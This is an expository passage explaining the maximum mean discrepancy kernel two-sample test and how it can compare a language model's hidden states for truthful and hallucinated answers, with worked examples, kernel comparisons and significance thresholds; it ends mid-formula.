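# The kernel two-sample test (maximum mean discrepancy) for comparing the hidden states of truthful and hallucinated generations

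## What is being compared, and what does a two-sample test decide?

The kernel two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same probability distribution. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is a distance between the two sets, computed from the similarities between pairs of observations. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) sets out the theory and applies the test to gene-expression measurements, brain recordings and database tables. The test can also be applied to a large language model's hidden states, the long vectors of numbers it computes while writing an answer. A researcher can record these vectors for correct answers and for answers the model has made up (hallucinations), and then test whether the two collections differ by more than chance would produce.

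### From an answer to a cloud of points

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes one vector, the hidden state, from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. Each layer contains attention heads, which run in parallel and combine information from different tokens, and each head produces its own output vector. The last layer's vector for the latest token determines the probabilities of the next token. The model selects a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

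In the notation of *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), $h_t^{(\ell)} \in \mathbb{R}^d$ is the hidden state for token $t$ after layer $\ell$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$. A ten-token answer therefore yields 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers.

A two-sample test usually uses one point per answer, so the experimenter must discard most of the answer's hidden states. Many studies keep a single layer and the last token, reasoning that the last state depends on everything before it. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), a method for detecting hallucinations, puts the question before the generated answer and keeps the last-token vector. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) lists relying on the last token among the field's flawed assumptions, because a signal about a fact in mid-sentence may not last until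 the end of the sentence. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that repetition and drift at the end of a generation often corrupt the final state. It recommends using the last token of the first sentence, since models have usually given their answer by then.

Another option is to average the vectors over all output tokens at a given layer, as the Chain-of-Embedding method does according to *D²HScore* (2025). The average is less sensitive to one bad position, but it dilutes the few tokens that hold the answer. One can also keep every token as a separate point, as *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) does for prompt and response. This produces a large sample from a single exchange, but the points depend heavily on one another. Timing also matters, because a state taken at the end of the question, before the answer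 exists, can reflect only the question and what the model has computed from it so far.

With one vector per answer, each answer is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a few hundred answers form a cloud of points. Du and colleagues describe a model's everyday output as a mixture of two populations, with a fraction $\pi$ of the answers coming from the hallucinated population and the rest from the truthful one. To run the test, someone first has to separate the two by labelling each answer as truthful or hallucinated.

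### What counts as a hallucination, and who assigns the label

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how researchers could disagree about what counts as a hallucination. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true. In machine translation, the word first meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarisation it meant content that the document does not support, even if true, and many authors now use it for any fluent falsehood. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations,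 which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the instructions, the supplied context or the model's own earlier text.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) turn faithfulness and factuality into labeling rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the question's reference answer does not support. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is specific, checkable and false. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the reference is "Canberra", and the model answers "Canberra, where Parliament has sat since 1927". The date is correct but absent from the reference, so the answer is a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but not under the factual rule.

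This matters in practice because researchers seldom label thousands of answers by hand. Instead, they compare each answer with the reference using a similarity score, or ask another language model to judge. Du and colleagues counted an answer as truthful when a learned similarity score exceeded 0.5. Valjakka and colleagues checked such automatic labels against those of a human who had labelled 900 answers by the factual rule. A second human labelled a subset of 300 and agreed with the first at a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4, judging the 300 answers from the model Mistral-7B with a prompt in the style of the faithfulness rule, reached a kappa of only 0.021 and flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the human had passed. With a prompt stating the factual rule, it reached 0.619 on the same answers. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed little, from 0.693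 to 0.706, so how much a loose instruction reduces agreement depends on how the particular judge interprets it.

Word-overlap scores tend to err the other way. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that ROUGE, the most common of them, was usually right when it flagged an answer as a hallucination, but it missed many.

The labels define the two populations in a two-sample test, so errors in them can do more than add noise. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra detail from answers that a faithfulness-style judge had assessed, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A "hallucinated" sample collected with such a judge is therefore partly a sample of wordier answers, and a test could detect the wordiness. When the model works from supplied documents, however, the faithfulness rule may be what the researcher wants.

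### The two-sample problem

The test compares $p$, the distribution of hidden states from truthful generations, with $q$, the distribution of hidden states from hallucinated ones. The researcher knows neither distribution but has $m$ points from $p$ and $n$ points from $q$. The null hypothesis is $p = q$ and the alternative is $p \neq q$. The test computes a statistic from the two samples and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a threshold.

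Two mistakes are possible. A Type I error is rejecting $p = q$ when it is true, which here means announcing a difference between truthful and hallucinated states that does not exist. A Type II error is accepting $p = q$ when the distributions differ. The level $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the probability of a Type I error. The researcher chooses it in advance, often at 0.05, and it determines the threshold. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis for a particular pair of distributions that do differ, so it equals one minus the probability of a Type II error. (The 2012 article has a slip at this point: its sentence on power describes the Type II error.)

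A test is consistent if, at a fixed level, its Type II error falls to zero as the samples grow. The kernel test is consistent under suitable conditions, but this does not guarantee that it will detect a difference in a sample of a given size. Gretton and colleagues give an example that defeats every two-sample test. In it, $p$ is a continuous distribution, and $q$ picks at random from 10,000 points drawn from $p$. The two distributions differ, since $q$ can produce only 10,000 values. Yet 100 draws from $q$ contain no repeat with a probability of about 0.61, and in that case they are distributed exactly like 100 draws from $p$. Failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that two populations of hidden states are the same, unless the researcher can say which differences the test had the power to detect.

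The test assumes that observations are independent, meaning that once the distribution is known, one point gives no further information about the next. Hidden states can easily violate this assumption. A model computes each token's state from those before it, so fifty tokens from one answer are far from independent, and a test that treats them as independent will tend to reject the null hypothesis too often. Answers to the same question also resemble each other, and if the truthful and hallucinated samples share questions, the two samples are dependent on each other too.

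### Why comparing averages is not enough

Comparing the average truthful vector with the average hallucinated one is sometimes enough, but it misses differences that leave the averages equal. Suppose a single coordinate takes the values −1 and +1 equally often in truthful answers, and −3 and +3 equally often in hallucinated ones. Both averages are zero, but the average of the squares is 1 in the first group and 9 in the second. A comparison of means cannot detect this large difference, no matter how much data there is.

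Gretton and colleagues compared two Gaussian distributions with the same mean but different variances, using 250 points from each, in up to 2,500 dimensions. They left out the t-test, the standard test for a difference in means, because its output would have been "irrelevant". They did include it when comparing recordings from the visual cortex of macaques with and without nerve spikes. When the two samples came from different conditions, the t-test accepted "same distribution" every time, while a version of the kernel test did so in 3.3% of cases. Part of the t-test's failure may have come from a poor estimate of how the 100 measured variables vary together, which the test also relies on.

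The hidden states of truthful and hallucinated answers may differ in spread. Du and colleagues suggest that truthful answers may gather near the centre of the cloud while hallucinated ones lie further out. Their score squares a point's position along a chosen direction, so it counts distance on either side of the centre.

### Where the test came from

The kernel test began in bioinformatics, where Borgwardt, Gretton and colleagues wanted to know whether measurements from different laboratories or platforms were similar enough to pool. Two distributions differ exactly when at least one function has a different average under each, so they built a statistic from the largest such difference in averages (*Integrating structured biological data by Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, 2006). *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*, by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, soon gave the general formulation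 and added a second test with guarantees at finite sample sizes.

In 2007, the same group developed the idea further in *A Kernel Approach to Comparing Distributions*, and Smola, Gretton and colleagues did so in *A Hilbert Space Embedding for Distributions*, stressing that the method compares distributions without first estimating their densities. This matters for hidden states because a few hundred points are too few to estimate a density in 4,096 dimensions. The 2012 journal article, first submitted in 2008, collected the proofs and added a faster version for large samples.

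### Two populations, or one answer?

A two-sample test assesses whether truthful and hallucinated hidden states have different distributions. This is easy to confuse with what a chatbot user wants to know, which is whether a particular answer is false. The test can detect a difference between the distributions even when they overlap too much to classify a single answer reliably.

The usual measure for the second question is the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated example above a random truthful one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions, then, as *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) notes, the AUROC follows directly from the standardised difference between the groups:

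$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{hal}} - \mu_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{hal}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{true}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Suppose hallucinated answers score higher by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 10,000 answers in each group the difference lies about seven standard errors from zero, and any sensible test will reject the null hypothesis. The AUROC is 0.53, which makes the score nearly useless for judging a single answer.

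One could try to apply the test to a single answer. Gretton and colleagues remark that asking whether one new point fits an existing sample is "in a way" a two-sample test whose second sample has size one, but a single point gives the test little data. Two later methods instead obtain larger samples for each answer. One uses the tokens of the prompt and the response, and the other, *MMD-Flagger* (2025), uses repeated answers to the same prompt.

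*Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024), an early study of hidden states, illustrates the gap. Duan, Yang and Tam took the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and fed each one to Llama-2 models twice, once followed by a correct answer and once by a wrong one. They recorded the last layer's state at the end of the question ($s_1$), after the wrong answer ($s_2$) and after the correct answer ($s_3$). They defined the awareness score as $\cos(s_1,s_2) - \cos(s_1,s_3)$, which is positive when the correct answer turns the state further from $s_1$ than the wrong answer does. For Llama-2 7B, the score averaged 0.051, with a t-statistic of 10.69 and a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-25}$.

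The t-statistic is very strong evidence of an average difference. But the average is only 0.37 standard deviations above zero (the t-statistic divided by the square root of 817). If the scores are roughly normal, about 35% of the questions scored below zero.

The direction of the difference was not stable either. On questions from another benchmark, HaluEval, the chat version of the model scored 0.074 with a relevant Wikipedia passage and −0.162 without it. Duan and colleagues marked the negative result as not significant because they had tested only for values above zero, but its t-statistic of −23.94 is strong evidence of a difference in the opposite direction. The study is also limited because the datasets supplied both answers. It therefore measured how the models process right and wrong text, which may differ from what happens when they produce it themselves.

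Since then, most work has used linear probes to address the question about single answers directly. A linear probe multiplies each entry of a hidden state $u$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, $\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top u)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 for probes on TruthfulQA. Other settings are harder. On the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Challenge, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports 0.693 from one direction in hidden-state space, compared with 0.578 from the model's probability for each answer.

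A high AUROC doesn't show how much the hidden states add to the information in the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a strong detector from output-side information, then added the hidden states. The AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice tasks, so much of what separates the two groups of hidden states in their experiments was already available from the output.

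## How does the maximum mean discrepancy measure a difference?

Gretton and colleagues define the MMD as the largest amount, over a set of functions, by which a function's average under the first distribution exceeds its average under the second. For a suitable set, this maximum has a closed form, so it can be computed without searching for the function.

### The largest difference in averages

Let $f$ be any function that turns a hidden state into a number. It could return one coordinate, the length of the vector or the output of a linear probe. The bounded continuous functions are enough to reveal any difference between $p$ and $q$ as a difference in averages. For a chosen class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, the MMD is the largest such difference:

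$$\text{MMD}[\mathcal{F}, p, q] = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big( \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_y[f(y)] \big),$$

where $x$ is a random draw from $p$ (truthful), $y$ is a random draw from $q$ (hallucinated), $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws, and "sup" is the maximum, or the limit if no single function reaches it.

The usefulness of the discrepancy depends on the choice of $\mathcal{F}$. A class containing only the individual coordinates would compare only means. The class of all continuous functions with values between −1 and +1 is too flexible. Given 200 truthful and 200 hallucinated states, all different, some function in this class equals +1 at every truthful state and −1 at every hallucinated one, so the estimated discrepancy is 2, the highest possible value. The estimate would be 2 even if both samples came from the same distribution, so it can't show whether the distributions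 differ. In 4,096 dimensions, even linear functions are flexible enough to cause a similar problem, because a flat boundary can separate 400 points in general position however they are labeled.

Gretton and colleagues therefore want a class of functions "rich enough" that the MMD is zero only when $p = q$, yet "restrictive" enough that the estimate from a sample converges quickly to the true value. In the 2008 version of their article, they showed that some older statistics fit the same definition with other classes. For data on a line, functions whose total rise and fall is at most 1 give the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Functions with a slope of at most 1 give the earth mover's distance, the smallest total of probability multiplied by distance moved that turns one distribution into the other.

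The earth mover's distance works in any number of dimensions, but its estimate converges slowly when there are many, according to *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009). The estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy converges at a rate that does not depend on the dimension, provided the kernel depends only on the difference between two points. This rate describes the estimation error and does not guarantee power, since the discrepancy itself may be tiny in high dimensions.

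### From a kernel to a distance

A kernel $k(x, y)$ scores the similarity of two points. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$, which the researcher must choose, sets the distance at which this happens.

A valid kernel is also an inner product of feature vectors. A feature map $\phi$ turns each point into a longer vector, and $k(x,y) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(y) \rangle$. For single numbers, the kernel $(1+xy)^2$ expands to $1 + 2xy + x^2y^2$, so its feature map is $\phi(x) = (1, \sqrt{2}\,x, x^2)$. The Gaussian kernel's feature vectors have infinitely many entries, but they never have to be computed because the calculation uses only their inner products, which the kernel gives directly.

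Each kernel has an associated space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Every function in this space has the form $f(x) = \langle f, \phi(x) \rangle$, a weighted combination of the features. For the kernel $(1+xy)^2$, these functions are the quadratics $a + bx + cx^2$. Gretton and colleagues take $\mathcal{F}$ to be the unit ball of this space, which is the set of functions whose norm $\lVert f \rVert$ (the length of the weight vector) is at most 1.

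The limit on the norm rules out the function that jumps between +1 and −1. For any $f$ in the unit ball,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert = \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(y,y) - 2k(x,y)}.$$

With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the values of $f$ at two points 0.1 apart differ by at most about 0.1, so a function in this class cannot take very different values at a truthful state and a nearby hallucinated one.

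The mean embedding of $p$ is the average feature vector, $\mu_p = \mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x)]$. Because $f$ is linear in the features, its average under $p$ is $\langle f, \mu_p \rangle$, and the difference between its two averages is $\langle f, \mu_p - \mu_q \rangle$. The inner product of a fixed vector with another of length at most 1 is largest when the two point the same way, and it then equals the length of the fixed vector. The search therefore ends with

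$$\text{MMD} = \lVert \mu_p - \mu_q \rVert.$$

Squaring this and replacing inner products of features with kernel values gives the formula that people use in practice:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are second, independent draws from $p$ and $q$. In words, it is the average similarity of two truthful states, plus that of two hallucinated states, minus twice the average similarity of a truthful state and a hallucinated one. If the label makes no difference, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

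The earlier coordinate has values ±1 in truthful answers and ±3 in hallucinated ones. Under the kernel $(1+xy)^2$, the mean embeddings are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, 9)$, so the MMD is 8. The kernel's feature map turns the difference in spread into a difference in means.

Random labelling errors shrink the MMD. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers labelled hallucinated really are, and the rest are ordinary draws from the truthful population. The mean embedding of this mixture lies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from the truthful embedding to the hallucinated one, so the squared MMD is multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$. If half the hallucination labels are wrong, the squared MMD falls by three quarters. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) uses the same relation for particle-physics data in which a few unusual events are mixed with ordinary ones. Systematic errors, such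 as a judge labelling wordy answers as hallucinated, can instead increase the squared MMD.

### Estimating it from two samples

With $m$ truthful states $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and $n$ hallucinated states $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the researcher replaces each average in the formula with an average over the sample. The unbiased estimate leaves out the comparison of each point with itself:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2_u = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

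The biased estimate keeps those comparisons and divides by $m^2$ and $n^2$:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2_b = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

A sample of four numbers is small enough to work through by hand. Let $X = \{0, 1\}$ and $Y = \{2, 3\}$, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. Each sample contains one pair of distinct points, and in both cases they are 1 apart, so the similarity within each sample is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$. The four cross-comparisons are:

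- 0 with 2: $e^{-2} = 0.135$
- 0 with 3: $e^{-4.5} = 0.011$
- 1 with 2: $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$
- 1 with 3: $e^{-2} = 0.135$

The mean similarity between points from different samples is 0.222, and the mean within each sample is 0.607. The unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is therefore $0.607 + 0.607 - 2 \times 0.222 = 0.769$. The biased estimate also includes each point's similarity with itself, which is 1. This raises the within-sample means to 0.803 and the estimate to 1.162.

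It may seem odd that an estimate of a squared distance can be negative, but the unbiased one can. There are three ways to divide the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 into two pairs:

| Division | Unbiased estimate | Biased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.769 | 1.162 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.124 | 0.567 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.645 | 0.220 |
| Average | 0 | 0.650 |

If the labels were meaningless, each division would be equally likely and the true squared MMD would be zero. An unbiased estimate would then average zero, so some of its values must be negative to offset the positive ones. In the last division, each point's nearest neighbours belong to the other sample, so the points resemble the other sample more than their own.

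The biased estimate is the squared distance between two actual averages of feature vectors, so it is never negative, but it is too large on average. When $k(x,x) = 1$, as with the Gaussian kernel, the expected excess is

$$\frac{1 - \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]}{m} + \frac{1 - \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]}{n}.$$

With 200 answers in each group and an average within-group similarity of 0.6, the biased estimate exceeds the true value by 0.004 on average, so it would average 0.004 even if truthful and hallucinated states did not differ. Comparing raw biased values between datasets of different sizes, or between a long answer and a short one, can therefore mislead.

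For samples of equal size, Gretton and colleagues also give a simpler unbiased estimate that pairs the points as $(x_i, y_i)$ and omits the comparison within each pair. In the four-number example, pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives 0.595, while pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 gives 0.942. Their average is the 0.769 found above. In large samples the omitted terms are a small share of the total, so the choice of pairing matters little.

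The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of points. For 300 truthful and 300 hallucinated answers there are 179,700 distinct pairs, which a computer handles easily. The length of the hidden state affects only the time needed to compute each similarity. To judge whether a value such as 0.769 is surprising, we also need to know how much the statistic varies when the distributions are equal.

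### Which differences a kernel can detect

The simplest kernel is the linear kernel, the inner product $k(x,y) = x^\top y$. Its feature map leaves each point unchanged, so the mean embedding is the mean, and the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two means. With this kernel, an MMD test on hidden states therefore tests whether the average truthful state differs from the average hallucinated one. With the kernel $(1 + x^\top y)^2$, the MMD also reflects differences in variances and covariances, but it is zero for any two distributions that have the same means, variances and covariances and differ only in other ways, such as how heavy their tails are.

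With a characteristic kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, as is the Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert_1/\sigma)$, where $\lVert x-y\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* uses the Laplacian kernel with the unbiased estimate to compare the vectors that attention heads produce for a prompt and its response.

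Sriperumbudur and colleagues found a simple criterion for kernels that depend only on the difference $x - y$. For these kernels, the MMD compares the averages of sine and cosine waves of every frequency under the two distributions:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \int \big|\mathbb{E}[e^{i\omega^\top x}] - \mathbb{E}[e^{i\omega^\top y}]\big|^2 \, d\Lambda(\omega).$$

Here $\omega$ is the frequency and $\Lambda$ is the weight that the kernel places on it, given by the kernel's Fourier transform. A bounded, continuous kernel of this type is characteristic exactly when every region of frequencies gets some weight. The kernel $\cos(x-y)$ is not characteristic because it puts all its weight on one frequency. It cannot distinguish a distribution concentrated at 0 from one concentrated at $2\pi$, since the wave has the same value at both points.

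With a characteristic kernel, the MMD between two different distributions is always positive, so the test could detect any difference given unlimited data. In a finite sample, however, the MMD can be too small to distinguish from noise. The Gaussian kernel gives every frequency some weight, but with a bandwidth of 1 the weight at frequency 5 is about four millionths of the weight at frequency 0. If two densities differ only by a ripple at frequency 5, which repeats every 1.26 units, their MMD is positive but tiny. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that, for broad classes of characteristic kernels, clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD. With a few hundred answers, the bandwidth strongly affects which differences the test detects.

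Statisticians had separately developed another measure, the energy distance, which uses distances between points in place of similarities:

$$D_E(p,q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert.$$

It looks like the squared MMD with $k(x,y) = -\lVert x-y\rVert$, and Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the match is exact. Minus the distance is not itself a valid kernel, because it is not an inner product of features. It becomes one after adding the distance of each point from some fixed origin:

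$$k(x,y) = \lVert x\rVert + \lVert y\rVert - \lVert x-y\rVert.$$

Each added term depends on only one point, so it cancels between the within-sample averages, which are added, and the cross average, which is subtracted. Sejdinovic and colleagues include a factor of one half in the kernel, so in their notation the energy distance is twice the squared MMD. This kernel is characteristic for distributions whose average distance from the origin is finite, and it has no bandwidth to set.

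If the distance is squared, giving $k(x,y) = -\lVert x-y\rVert^2$, the spread of each population adds as much to the cross term as it removes through the within-sample terms. This leaves $2\lVert \mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[y]\rVert^2$, twice the squared distance between the means. A researcher who mistakenly enters squared distances in the energy formula therefore compares only the means.

The table shows the result of applying each kernel to the coordinate with values ±1 in truthful answers and ±3 in hallucinated ones. Kernels that need a bandwidth use a value of 1. The kernels have different scales, so it is only meaningful to compare whether their results are zero or non-zero.

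| Kernel | What the squared MMD measures | Value for ±1 against ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| $xy$ (linear) | Squared distance between means | 0 |
| $(1+xy)^2$ | Differences in mean and variance | 64 |
| Gaussian | Any difference | 0.932 |
| Laplacian | Any difference | 0.915 |
| Minus the distance | Any difference (energy distance) | 2 |
| Minus the squared distance | Twice the squared distance between means | 0 |

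Exponents between 0 and 2 also give valid versions of the energy distance, and Sejdinovic and colleagues compared several on artificial data. Higher exponents did better when two Gaussian distributions differed in the mean of a single coordinate, while lower exponents did better on fine-grained differences. For example, an exponent of 1/3 gave almost no errors when one distribution was a Gaussian with a rapid ripple added. The ordinary energy distance and a Gaussian kernel performed about equally well on differences in mean. The Gaussian kernel did much better when the distributions differed in the variance of a single coordinate, but the gap narrowed as the number of dimensions increased and both began to fail. No kernel was best in every test, so choosing one means guessing how truthful and hallucinated states differ.

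### The witness function: where the difference lies

The MMD is one number, but the function that attains the maximum, called the witness function, shows where the two distributions differ. Since it points in the direction of $\mu_p - \mu_q$, its value at a point $t$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$f^*(t) = \mathbb{E}_x[k(x,t)] - \mathbb{E}_y[k(y,t)].$$

This is the average similarity of $t$ to the truthful states minus its average similarity to the hallucinated ones. Replacing the two expectations with sample averages gives an estimate of it.

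Gretton and colleagues illustrate the witness function with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, both with mean 0 and variance 1, so neither a linear nor a quadratic kernel can tell them apart. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its density at zero is 0.71, against 0.40 for the Gaussian, and is higher again beyond about ±2.3. They estimated the witness function from 20,000 samples using a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.5, with the Gaussian distribution as $p$. The curve is negative at the centre, positive on either side of it, where the Gaussian density is higher, and negative again in the tails. It is farther from zero where the densities differ more, as far as the smoothness of the kernel allows. Swapping the two distributions flips the curve's sign, as in the figure in the 2008 version.

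We can't draw such a curve over 4,096 dimensions, but we can compute the witness function at each recorded answer and sort the answers by its value. If $p$ is the distribution of truthful states, a high value means that the answer's hidden state lies where truthful states are relatively common, and a low value means that it lies where hallucinated states are. Reading the answers at both ends of the list may suggest what the test has detected. For example, if the answers with the lowest values are mostly long, the difference may have more to do with length than with truth.

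A witness function value near zero can mean either that both kinds of state are equally common nearby or that there are hardly any states nearby. Dorigo stresses that the function measures how strongly a point supports a systematic difference between the populations, and that a very unusual point may not support one. Under a Gaussian kernel, a bizarre hallucination whose hidden state is far from all the others would score close to zero, while an unremarkable one in a region where hallucinations are slightly overrepresented would score lower.

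Scoring the same answers used in the estimate creates another problem, because each answer is compared with itself. With a Gaussian kernel, this adds $1/m$ to the score of every truthful answer and subtracts $1/n$ from the score of every hallucinated one. In high dimensions, the similarities between different points may vary little, so this shift could make the two groups look separable even if their distributions were identical. Dorigo's remedy is to leave each answer out of the average when scoring it.

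In the four-number example, the ordinary witness function is 0.730 at 0, 0.432 at 1, $-0.432$ at 2 and $-0.730$ at 3. Its average over $X$ exceeds its average over $Y$ by 1.162, which is the biased estimate of the squared MMD. Leaving each point out of the calculation of its own value lowers the values at 0 and 1 to 0.533 and 0.236, and the difference in averages becomes 0.769, the unbiased estimate. Each answer's score therefore shows how much it contributed to the test statistic.

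According to *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017), the estimate of the witness function works poorly in high dimensions, and Lloyd and Ghahramani, who used it to check statistical models against data, recommended reducing the number of dimensions first. For hidden states, this could mean keeping a few dozen directions along which the states vary most, but this could discard the direction that separates truthful from hallucinated answers.

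With a linear kernel, the witness function is $f^*(t) = t^\top(\mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[y])$, which scores a hidden state by its position along the line joining the two averages. This is a linear probe whose weight vector is the average truthful state minus the average hallucinated state, or the mean shift with its sign reversed.

Trained classifiers can play the same role. Gretton and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that two distributions can be compared by training a classifier to output +1 on one sample and −1 on the other. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) notes that using the classifier's accuracy as the test statistic is equivalent to using the difference in its average output. The paper advises against reducing the output to two values, because a continuous score gives a less variable statistic and more power. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) proposes learning the witness function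 directly, without first choosing a kernel for the test. The method learns the function on one part of the data and tests the difference in averages on the rest, because a function usually separates the sample it was fitted to better than it separates new data.

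## How large must the discrepancy be to count as evidence?

The samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} gave an unbiased squared MMD of 0.769. To judge whether such a value is evidence that the underlying distributions differ, we need a threshold that the statistic would rarely exceed if they were the same. Mathematical bounds can provide a threshold, but shuffling the labels usually gives a much lower one with the same limit on the false positive rate.

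### Thresholds that hold for any distribution

Gretton and colleagues give two thresholds that require no knowledge of the distributions. Both assume samples of equal size $m$ and kernel values between 0 and $K$. At level $\alpha$, the test based on the biased estimate rejects $p = q$ when

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}_b \ge \sqrt{\frac{2K}{m}}\left(1 + \sqrt{2\log\tfrac{1}{\alpha}}\right),$$

and the test based on the unbiased estimate rejects it when

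$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2_u \ge \frac{4K}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\alpha}}.$$

A Gaussian kernel has $K = 1$. With 100 answers in each group and a significance level of 0.05, the threshold for the biased estimate of the MMD is $0.141 \times 3.448 = 0.488$, or 0.238 when squared. The threshold for the unbiased estimate, which is an estimate of the squared MMD, is $0.4 \times 1.731 = 0.692$.

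In the formula for the biased estimate, the term $\sqrt{2K/m}$ bounds the estimate's average value when $p = q$. The rest of the formula bounds how far a particular sample can stray from that average. This second bound comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which applies because replacing any one of the 200 points moves the estimate by at most 0.014. The threshold for the unbiased estimate comes from a similar inequality by Hoeffding.

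| Answers per group | Threshold for the biased estimate, squared | Threshold for the unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.238 | 0.692 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

With a Gaussian kernel, neither estimate can exceed 2, so these tests cannot reject the null hypothesis with fewer than 12 answers per group.

Both thresholds are also far higher than they need to be. Suppose we draw two samples of 100 points each from a standard normal distribution and use a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. The squared biased estimate exceeds about 0.024 only 5% of the time, and the unbiased estimate exceeds about 0.015 equally rarely. The distribution-free thresholds are roughly 10 and 45 times as high, respectively. If the two distributions had means one standard deviation apart, the squared MMD would be 0.177, which is below both thresholds even though chance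 almost never produces a value that large.

The thresholds are so high partly because they must hold for the worst possible distribution, and partly because they are based on bounds for the statistic's fluctuations rather than on its actual distribution. Gretton and colleagues note that the same Hoeffding bound holds for a much noisier estimate that uses only a small fraction of the pairs, so the bound must be loose for the full estimate.

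Their experiments show that distribution-free tests can miss a real difference. They compared gene-expression measurements from healthy and tumour tissue, using samples of size 25 with 12,600 measurements per observation. Both distribution-free tests accepted "same distribution" in all 1,000 repetitions. The same unbiased statistic with a threshold from resampling did so in 1.0% of them.

### What chance alone produces

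A less wasteful threshold requires the distribution of the statistic when $p = q$, called its null distribution. For large samples of equal size, the result of Gretton and colleagues reduces to

$$m\,\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2_u \;\to\; 2\sum_{l=1}^{\infty} \lambda_l\,(c_l^2 - 1),$$

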